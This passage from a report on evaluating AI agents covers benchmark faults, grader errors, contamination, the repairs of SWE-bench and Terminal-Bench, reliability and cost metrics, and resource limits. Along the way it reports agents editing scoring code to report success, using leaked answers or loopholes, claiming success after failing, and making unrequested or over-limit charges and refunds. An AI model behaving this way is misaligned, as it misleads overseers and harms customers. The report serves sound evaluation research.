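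The seven benchmarks counted as having weak task validity also include some with large faults and some with small ones. BIRD, a test of database queries, doesn't reset its database between runs, so one run can affect the next. But MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, is among the seven only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. Cybench, a set of security exercises, passed every check on tasks and grading.

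SWE-bench Verified passed every check on its tasks, partly because they came from real repairs and so seemed solvable. OpenAI's later audit found that many of them were nearly impossible as written. Completing the checklist from a benchmark's documentation therefore doesn't replace examining the tasks.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen its tasks or solutions in training. Agents can also find answers during a run. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which coding agents found the fix in a later version of the project and security agents found published solutions online. They also list cases in which agents changed the scoring code to report success.

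Developers can prevent many shortcuts by keeping the answers and grader out of the agent's reach and blocking internet access. Contamination is harder to deal with because isolating the test environment can't remove what the model learned in training, but private or newly written tasks reduce the risk. Both problems can distort comparisons because agents may differ in what their models saw in training and in how readily they take shortcuts.

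### Environments that change after release

Like BrowseComp, the web-agent benchmark Online-Mind2Web has changed along with the web. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of its tasks changed in some way within a year. An agent tested later may therefore fail tasks that an earlier one could have solved.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend freezing the test environment when a benchmark is released. If a test needs a live service, the evaluator can rerun the reference solution shortly before each comparison. If a solution that used to pass now fails, the score reflects changes in the environment as well as the agent's performance.

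### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had an unusually thorough review before release. People and language models examined the tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat. Even so, within months its public trackers held more than 50 open defect reports. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) then audited all 89 tasks. One AI agent gathered each task's files, old runs and user reports. A second labelled defects and proposed repairs, and a third challenged the second agent's conclusions and ran the reference solution. Human maintainers decided what to change.

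Version 2.1 of the benchmark revised 28 tasks, or 31%. In 16 of these tasks, the instructions and tests disagreed. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. Changes in outside software or websites had affected 12 tasks, and eight had environment faults such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and scores rose by up to 12 points. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the revised tasks, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80%. Some repairs lowered the pass rate. On a typesetting task, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old grader no longer had its reference answer and was accepting wrong output.

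The order of the agents changed much less. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). With 19 agents, this corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places, and no agent moved more than three. Some of these moves may be due to chance, since each agent was run separately on each version.

A move of one or two places can still change which agent someone chooses between two neighbours on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost points, probably because 19 of the 28 revised tasks were hard and the repairs didn't help agents that rarely solve such tasks.

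Wrong grading also affects cost comparisons. In a conference abstract about the same audit, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report that on the changed tasks, 28.8% of the tokens used in runs that version 2.0 marked as failed had produced work that version 2.1 accepts.

### Why rankings can survive faulty grading

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share p of its runs, and the grader rejects a share r of correct runs and accepts a share w of wrong ones. The agent's observed score is then

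p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

If r and w are the same for two agents, the observed gap between them is (1 − r − w)(p₁ − p₂). The order stays the same as long as r + w is less than 1, but both the scores and the gap are wrong.

According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, which developed a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, used a language model as the judge to estimate how often SWE-bench Pro's tests are wrong. It estimated that they rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At these rates, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would score about 42%, and a true lead of 10 points would show up as about 6.8 points.

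If the rates applied equally to every agent and every task, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, but the best published score is 80.3%. Datacurve sampled only 30 tasks, which may have been worse than average, and the best models may be good at guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require.

When r differs between agents, the ranking can change too. Suppose two agents both truly succeed 60% of the time and w is 8.5% for both. If the grader rejects 24% of the first agent's correct runs and 10% of the second's, they score 49.0% and 57.4%. The second agent appears 8.4 percentage points better, although they are equally good.

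Terminal-Bench 2.0's task environments lacked a software package that Claude Code needed, which crashed the agent. This could put Claude Code at a disadvantage against scaffolds that didn't need the package. Buchanan and colleagues cite a report by Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, that fixing this and other problems in the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 52.4% to 57.9%.

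Shortcuts can also favour one agent. VentureBeat's report on DeepSWE mentions Claude Opus exploiting a loophole in a benchmark. If competing agents don't use the same loophole, Opus's score rises relative to theirs even though it is no better at the work.

How a benchmark is repaired can also make scores incomparable. Z.ai's corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 usually added the hidden requirement to the instructions, which tells the agent part of the solution. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Scores on these two versions shouldn't be compared directly, even though both repair the same benchmark.

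### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and OpenAI selected 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

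OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For instance, one task description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.

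The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that score.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems, and all three reproduced details of some descriptions or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a later version of the software.

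The two faults make each other worse, because a test that requires an unstated detail favors a model that has seen the solution. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show how many points each model gained this way, so it can't be used to correct the rankings.

An audit led OpenAI to retract its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the public tasks. OpenAI reports that human reviewers judged 249 of these broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions called for one space when the hidden test required two. The reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so the others may also have faults.

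According to The Decoder, OpenAI named no successor this time. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". AI Engineer, a conference organiser, reports that DeepSWE has replaced SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis' coding index. DeepSWE has 113 newly written tasks, and Epoch AI notes that its graders check what the program does instead of requiring a particular implementation. Datacurve put the graders' wrong acceptance rate at 0.3% and their wrong rejection rate at 1.1%, but it was assessing its own benchmark.

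Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) instead uses detailed criteria to grade whether a project could accept the code. Cognition sells its own coding agent, so outside checks would be useful too.

### Reading the logs

A pass or fail grade doesn't show how an agent reached its result, so Kirgis and colleagues argue that a credible evaluation needs log analysis, which means systematically reading what the agent received, did and submitted. Logs can show that an agent copied an answer, or that it failed because a tool was missing. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

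Logs can also show differences between agents with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same success rate over five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

One objection is that developers should build better benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable. A second objection is that only results matter, so a shortcut that works is a success. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark should predict performance elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. This answer is convincing for leaked answers, but less so for a method that would work just as well in real use.

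A more practical objection is that using a model to read logs can be expensive. A log can contain millions of tokens, and analysts may have to pay for a strong model to read it several times while they refine their instructions. People must also check a sample of the model's verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is still cheaper than running more tests, because the agent's model has to process its growing history at every step, while the model reading the log goes through it only a few times.

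Automated checks of benchmark tasks make many mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues had two models look for faulty τ-bench tasks, GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers considered faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. The researchers had started their manual review from an automated list, which may make these results look better than they are.

Using two models doesn't solve the problem. Both flagged the same 29 tasks as flawed, but at least six of those were sound according to the researchers. Human reviewers also disagree. A team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on the researchers' list. In the Terminal-Bench audit, the reported accuracy implies that the automated process flagged about 35 tasks, 20 of which the maintainers revised, and missed eight others that they revised. Automated reading is useful for deciding which tasks people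 should examine, but not for removing tasks from a comparison without human review.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the analysis should find out, then checking that the logs contain everything needed to judge it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also begins with the purpose, and its example uses logs from Cybench's 40 tasks to check whether the test worked. Analysts should next compare the automated labels with human ones on logs they did not use to write the labelling instructions. Finally, they should count how often the labelled behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. A shortcut that agents attempt only in failed runs hasn't inflated their scores.

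Outsiders can do this only if they can see the logs. Benchmark developers and AI companies may hesitate to publish them because of privacy, trade secrets and the risk that future models will train on the answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the tasks. The publisher can often calculate the second score without new runs, by leaving the faulty tasks out of the runs it already has.

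## Choosing metrics that fit the decision

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in price, speed, reliability and the harm they do when they fail, even if the tasks are sound and the grader makes no mistakes. Which of these matters depends on the decision. An operator that lets an agent repair faults unsupervised overnight needs it to succeed every time, while a programmer who can test five attempts needs only one of them to work.

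In this table, p is the probability that an agent solves a given task in one attempt, and k is a number of attempts.

| Metric | Definition | What it rewards | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Accepted runs ÷ all runs | Finishing the whole task | Harmless and disastrous failures both count as zero |
| Partial completion | Average share of a task's requirements met | Progress on long tasks | Half-finished work may be useless or harmful |
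| Time | From the start of a run to its end | Fast work | Busy servers slow down any agent |
| Steps | Model calls per run | Short runs | An agent that gives up early takes few steps |
| Tool calls | Commands issued per run | Few actions | An agent may skip checks it should have made |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes per run | Brief work | Models split text differently and charge different prices |
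| Money per solved task | Cost of all runs ÷ solved tasks | Cheap successes | The cost of the unsolved tasks is missing |
| Success within k attempts | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | Solving a task at least once | Somebody must recognise the attempt that worked |
| Success in all k attempts | pᵏ | Solving a task every time | One failure counts as much as k failures |

### Partial credit and effort

Measuring partial completion is most useful when agents rarely finish whole tasks. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, every agent that Kapoor and colleagues tested solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, so for part of their analysis they counted a run as successful if the agent solved any subtask.

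Partial credit is riskier when incomplete work can do damage. An agent that cancels a passenger's old flight and fails to book the new one has met half of the requirements but left the passenger worse off. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for computer access. Their grader accepts a run only if every check passes. In 43% of the 79,853 failed runs they analysed, the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for. A score that only counts completed requirements would miss these changes. The agent's own report of success is a poor metric too, because in 85% of the failed runs it had ended the conversation as if it had finished.

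Measures of effort can make a bad agent look efficient. In the same study, MiniMax-M2.5 made the fewest tool calls, 5.6 per run, and solved 0.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.4 made 11.1 calls and solved 65.4%. Steps and tool calls are therefore best compared on tasks both agents solve. Even then, the number of steps depends on the scaffold, because some scaffolds let a model make several tool calls in one step.

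### The price of a solved task

If an agent's runs cost c on average and a share s of them succeed, each solved task costs c/s. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) requires the cost to include failed attempts, recovery from errors and the effort of reviewing the work.

Suppose one agent costs 10 cents per run and solves 30% of tasks, while another costs 40 cents and solves 80%. The first costs 33 cents per solved task and the second 50 cents, so the first looks cheaper. But if a person has to finish every unsolved task at a cost of h, the average total per task is

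c + (1 − s)h

With h at $5, the first agent costs $3.60 per task in total and the second $1.40. The first is cheaper only if a person can finish a task for less than 60 cents. The calculation also assumes somebody notices every failure.

Minimising this total is the same as maximising s − c/h, the success rate minus a penalty for cost. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) applied to τ²-bench a rule that trades success against cost, and found that including cost changes which agent ranks first.

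Costs differ far more than success rates. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports costs per solved task from 0.6 cents for GPT-4.1 Nano to 41.6 cents for Claude Opus 5, a 69-fold range.

### Success within k attempts and in all k attempts

Suppose two agents both average 70%. The first always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second solves every task with probability 0.7, independently each time. After five attempts at each task, their results look like this:

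| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Success in at least one of five attempts | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% |
| Success in all five attempts | 70% | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% |

The second agent is better when attempts are easy to check, as they are for a programmer with good tests. The first is better for unattended work, because its owner can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

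For both metrics, the tester must restore the environment before each attempt. An airline can't do this with real customers. If the agent's first attempt cancels the wrong flight, a successful second attempt doesn't undo the harm.

Testers usually estimate both metrics from n attempts per task, where n is at least k. If c of the n attempts succeeded, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives these estimates for the task:

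- Success within k attempts: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- Success in all k attempts: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in four attempts out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the estimate for succeeding twice in a row is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate for succeeding within two attempts is 100%.

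The tester should calculate these figures for each task and then average them. Raising the overall success rate to the power k instead would give 16.8% for the first agent above, when the correct figure is 70%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this shortcut never overstates success in all k attempts and understates it whenever p varies between tasks.

A worse mistake is to treat the unit tests that check a program as if they were separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the example of an agent that submits one program, which passes four of its ten tests. Putting n = 10 and c = 4 into the pass@k formula gives a 97.6% chance of success within five attempts, although the agent made only one attempt and it failed.

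Readers also need to check that two scores use the same k. Huang found that allowing four attempts instead of one raised scores on τ²-bench by 17.7 to 20.4 points. A vendor that reports success within four attempts can therefore seem far ahead of a competitor that reports a single attempt.

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each task, with the same prompts and tools. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests sorting tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never. Li and colleagues' counts for four of the models are:

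| Model | Average success rate | Tasks always solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are a real example of the difference between the two imaginary agents. Their average success rates are too close to tell apart, but Astra solved more than three times as many tasks in all 20 attempts, while Kimi K3 solved 116 more tasks at least once. Among the 18 models, Astra ranks fifth on average success, second on success in all 20 attempts and eleventh on success in at least one. Kimi K3 ranks first on success in at least one attempt. Claude Opus 5 ranks ninth on that metric and first on the other two.

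### Accuracy against cost

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard partly because evaluators rarely reported what their agents cost. It covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The test harness ran agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

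The leaderboard plots each agent's accuracy against its cost. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent, or mixture of agents, achieves higher accuracy for the same money or less. Mixtures count because a buyer can send 30% of tasks to one agent and 70% to another, which gives an accuracy and a cost between theirs. A buyer who cares only about accuracy and cost has no reason to choose an agent below the frontier.

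On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven, and GPT-5 and o4-mini with low reasoning effort were each on it for four. The frontier includes cheap agents with modest accuracy, so an agent on it may still not be accurate enough for the job.

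Higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in the scaffold SeeAct scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40% for $1,577. But cheaper scaffolds could also be less accurate. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with specialised ones on CORE-Bench and a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 20 of 24.

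The paper's abstract reports that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the detailed result is weaker. Accuracy with more reasoning was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Even if none of the 21 were ties, 36 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 21 heads about one time in five. Most results also came from single runs, and "high" effort for Anthropic's models meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens. The finding that more reasoning often didn't help these 2025 models is useful to someone paying for the extra tokens, but it isn't enough to conclude that more reasoning usually makes agents worse.

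Kapoor and colleagues also had GPT-5 search 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts, errors and harmful actions. People checked samples of the flagged logs and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. The researchers didn't measure how many cases GPT-5 had missed.

All eight cases in which agents found benchmark answers online involved AssistantBench, a test of web research. In two of the published examples, the agent noticed the answer but continued without using it.

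In the τ-bench logs, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. Both scored zero, as would an agent that declined either request.

These examples came from τ-bench's few-shot scaffold, which shows the model solved tasks. Some of those tasks were from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak only after spending about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and they threw out all of the scaffold's scores.

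### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way each time. Robustness means coping with changed conditions, predictability means knowing when one is likely to fail, and safety means limiting the damage. They divide these into twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1:

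| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
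| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool failures ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with renamed or reordered data |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
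| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations, rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

The final version of the paper covers 15 models, each of which attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. To test robustness, the researchers reworded each task five times, changed the format of data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was.

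The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Across models released over 24 months, this score rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes still varied a lot between runs. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, yet some did noticeably worse when given reworded instructions.

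Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results online. The newest models it covers include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the new models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the table, at 80.0%, ranks third on reliability.

The tracker doesn't yet cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. In Li and colleagues' tests, both were far more consistent than GPT-5.4, although Kimi K3 was less consistent. The claim that consistency barely rises with accuracy may therefore already be too pessimistic.

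### Problems with the reliability scores

Four outside readers found a mistake in the original formula for outcome consistency. The formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three.

The corrected formula still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but over only a few runs its successes and failures rarely balance exactly, so its expected score is 1 divided by the number of runs. That is 0.20 for five runs and 0.05 for twenty, so scores from tests with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

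An agent can also be consistent by always failing. The tracker's least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but ranks fifth of 15 in outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure reliability separately from accuracy, so a buyer has to look at both.

The overall score has risen slowly partly because every agent in the tracker already scores at least 0.84 on robustness, which makes up a third of the average and has little room to improve. This doesn't explain the weak results on discrimination, where no agent scores above 0.75.

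Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their safety score can hide one too, because it is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, a difference that averages hide. It also argues that for agents that act on outside systems, evaluators should measure whether people can control the agents and recover from their mistakes.

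Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. They also call their choice of metrics and weights subjective. A company that wants an agent for creative work, for example, may not care whether the agent takes the same steps every time.

### Worst cases and tails

Someone who is accountable for an agent's mistakes may care more about its worst runs than its average. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used three metrics for this on their repaired version of ComtradeBench, the data-collection test whose original grader accepted invented records. The worst case is the lowest score of any run. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average score of the worst runs, here the worst fifth. The third metric is the share of runs that score at least 0.9.

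Each model had 50 runs, spread over five tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, nearly tied on average:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Share of runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |
| Average of the worst fifth | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0 | 0.787 |

GPT-5 is better on the first two metrics and Haiku on the last two. GPT-5 is the better choice if the buyer can only use a complete set of records, while Haiku is better if an incomplete set is acceptable but an empty or wrong one would cause serious trouble.

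An agent's worst results can have a simple cause. GPT-4o averaged 0.805, but on one task it scored either 0 or 1. When the researchers repeated this task 30 times, GPT-4o started by requesting page 0, an off-by-one error. It succeeded in all 14 runs in which it then tried a different page number and failed in all 16 in which it didn't. A developer could probably fix this with a clearer error message, but couldn't identify the problem from the average alone.

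An agent's worst-case score depends on the number of runs, because each extra run can lower it but never raise it. If an agent fails completely in 2% of runs, ten runs will include such a failure about 18% of the time, and fifty runs about 64% of the time. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of runs for each agent. These metrics also provide little information when the grader only passes or fails a run. One failure makes the worst case zero, and any agent that fails at least a fifth of the time gets zero for its worst fifth. For such tests, the tester needs to grade how much harm each failure does.

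### When the ranking depends on the metric

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines two benchmarks in which agents make programs faster. GSO counts each task as a success or failure. SWE-fficiency scores each task by the speed achieved and takes the harmonic mean of the scores, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score. One very low score can greatly reduce this mean. If 99 tasks score 1 and one task scores the minimum of 0.001, the harmonic mean is 100 / (99 + 1,000), or about 0.09.

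On SWE-fficiency, the ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in an agent's final score, which is a harmonic mean. When the researchers limited how much one task could lower the score, six of eight agents changed rank and 8 of the 28 pairs switched order, although the agents' work was the same. The harmonic mean suits a buyer who can't tolerate even one badly slowed program. A success rate would be a better guide for someone who tests every change before using it and can discard the bad ones.

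A ranking can also change with the group of tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads in overall success but comes third in customer support. The small model Muse Glimmer 30B comes twelfth overall and first in customer support. A company that needs an agent only for customer support should use the customer support ranking. But a vendor could search many metrics for one on which its agent happens to lead, so a buyer should choose the metric before seeing the results.

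Smaller changes to a metric often make little difference. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scores 16 research agents on the breadth and depth of their reports. It also tested different weights in its formulas, and no change reversed the order of more than two of the 120 pairs of agents by a meaningful margin. These changes adjusted one way of scoring, whereas switching from average success to success in all attempts selects for a different kind of agent.

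### Metrics that depend on hosting or price

Running times and costs measured in one deployment need adjustment before they apply to another. A run's time depends on how fast the hosting company serves the model, how busy its servers are and how quickly the tools respond. Kapoor and colleagues don't trust their own timings, because running hundreds of tests in parallel causes delays that a normal user wouldn't see.

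Cost depends on the date, the contract and any discount for text that the model has already processed. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from September 2025, and for one scaffold they counted the full price even for text that qualified for a discount. Claude Opus 4.1 was on their frontier of accuracy and cost in one benchmark out of eight, but it was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three. A price cut could therefore put it on the cost frontier in more benchmarks without any change in its behavior.

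If testers publish token counts, readers can recalculate costs with their own prices. The counts must separate new input, discounted input and output, because these have different prices. A run that uses 200,000 tokens of new input at $1 per million and 5,000 tokens of output at $10 per million costs 25 cents. The same run costs 12.5 cents for an operator whose contract halves both prices. Readers can't recalculate time this way, so an operator has to measure it on its own systems.

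The number of steps, tool calls and tokens an agent uses doesn't depend on price, but it does depend on the scaffold and the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues' resource consistency score includes variation in time and cost, so an unsteady hosting service can lower an agent's overall reliability score.

Even a success rate can depend on how the model is hosted. Li and colleagues counted a run as failed if an error from the model's provider ended it. If a test has a time limit, a run that is correct so far can also fail because the provider is too slow for it to finish.

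## Giving each agent the same resources, limits and services

A tester chooses how much memory, time and money each agent gets, which company hosts its model and which model plays the customer. Each choice can change the score. Most of these settings belong to the conditions e in S(m, c, e, j). Reasoning effort is part of the scaffold c, though, and a provider that hosts an altered copy of a model changes m. The tester should fix each setting before the first run, or at least record it:

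| Setting | How it changes a result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and processors | Programs crash without enough memory and run slowly on few processors | Amounts for each task |
| Enforcement of those limits | Some systems stop a run at the first excess, others tolerate short peaks | Reserved amount and cut-off point |
| Time | Slow agents fail tasks they could finish | Limit per task, and whether the agent knows it |
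| Tokens or money | Agents that write a lot stop too early | What counts towards the limit, and prices |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning takes more tokens and time | Name of the setting and tokens actually used |
| Attempts | Extra submissions give extra chances | Number, feedback, and which attempt counts |
| Network access | Agents can download tools or look up answers | Blocked sites and instructions to the agent |
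| Parallel load | Runs on one machine share its processors and bandwidth | Number of simultaneous runs |
| Model version and precision | Two services with the same name may run different models | Provider, dated version and number format |
| Simulated user | Some simulated customers are easier to help | Model, version and prompt |

### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processors

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computers, the scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) attributes the mismatch to how the company enforced the benchmark's resource limits.

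A container system reserves an amount of memory for each container and kills the container if its memory use reaches a separate limit. Anthropic had set both the reservation and the limit to the amount that Terminal-Bench specifies for the task. If a program briefly needed a little more, the system killed the container and the run failed. The leaderboard's hosting service lets containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

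Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. In the results below, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect:

| | Strict limits | Three times the specified resources | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Success rate compared with strict limits | – | No clear difference (p = 0.40) | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

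Infrastructure errors fell with each increase in resources, but the success rate barely changed until the agent had three times the specified amount. Most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was pursuing an approach that didn't work and extra memory only let it continue.

When the limit was raised from three times the specified resources to no cap, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6. Fewer crashes would explain less than half of that gain, even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded. Without a cap, the agent could also use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

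One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which model does better on this task.

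Other Claude models showed the same trend to varying degrees, but Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks set the kill limit far enough above the reserved amount to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met both conditions. Whether scores are "within noise" depends on the number of runs, and a small experiment can miss even a large effect, so testers who use this rule should also report how large a difference they could have detected.

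Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their settings. This threshold comes from an experiment on memory and processors, but differences in time limits can have larger effects.

### Time limits

Terminal-Bench 2.1 sets a separate time limit for each task, from 6 to 200 minutes according to *No More, No Less* (2026). Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on this version had timed out. The share was 68% for Claude Code and 18% for Gemini CLI. The grader still checks the work of an agent that times out, and it passed 11.8% of these runs.

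Buchanan and colleagues then gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but most of this gap disappeared with more time. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower, which still matters to someone who needs the work done quickly.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with its time and memory limits and again without them. They used their own scaffold, with small adjustments for each model family, and five runs per task. They summarise the gain from removing the limits as roughly 5 to 10 points, but their detailed results range from 0.7 to 11.9:

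| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

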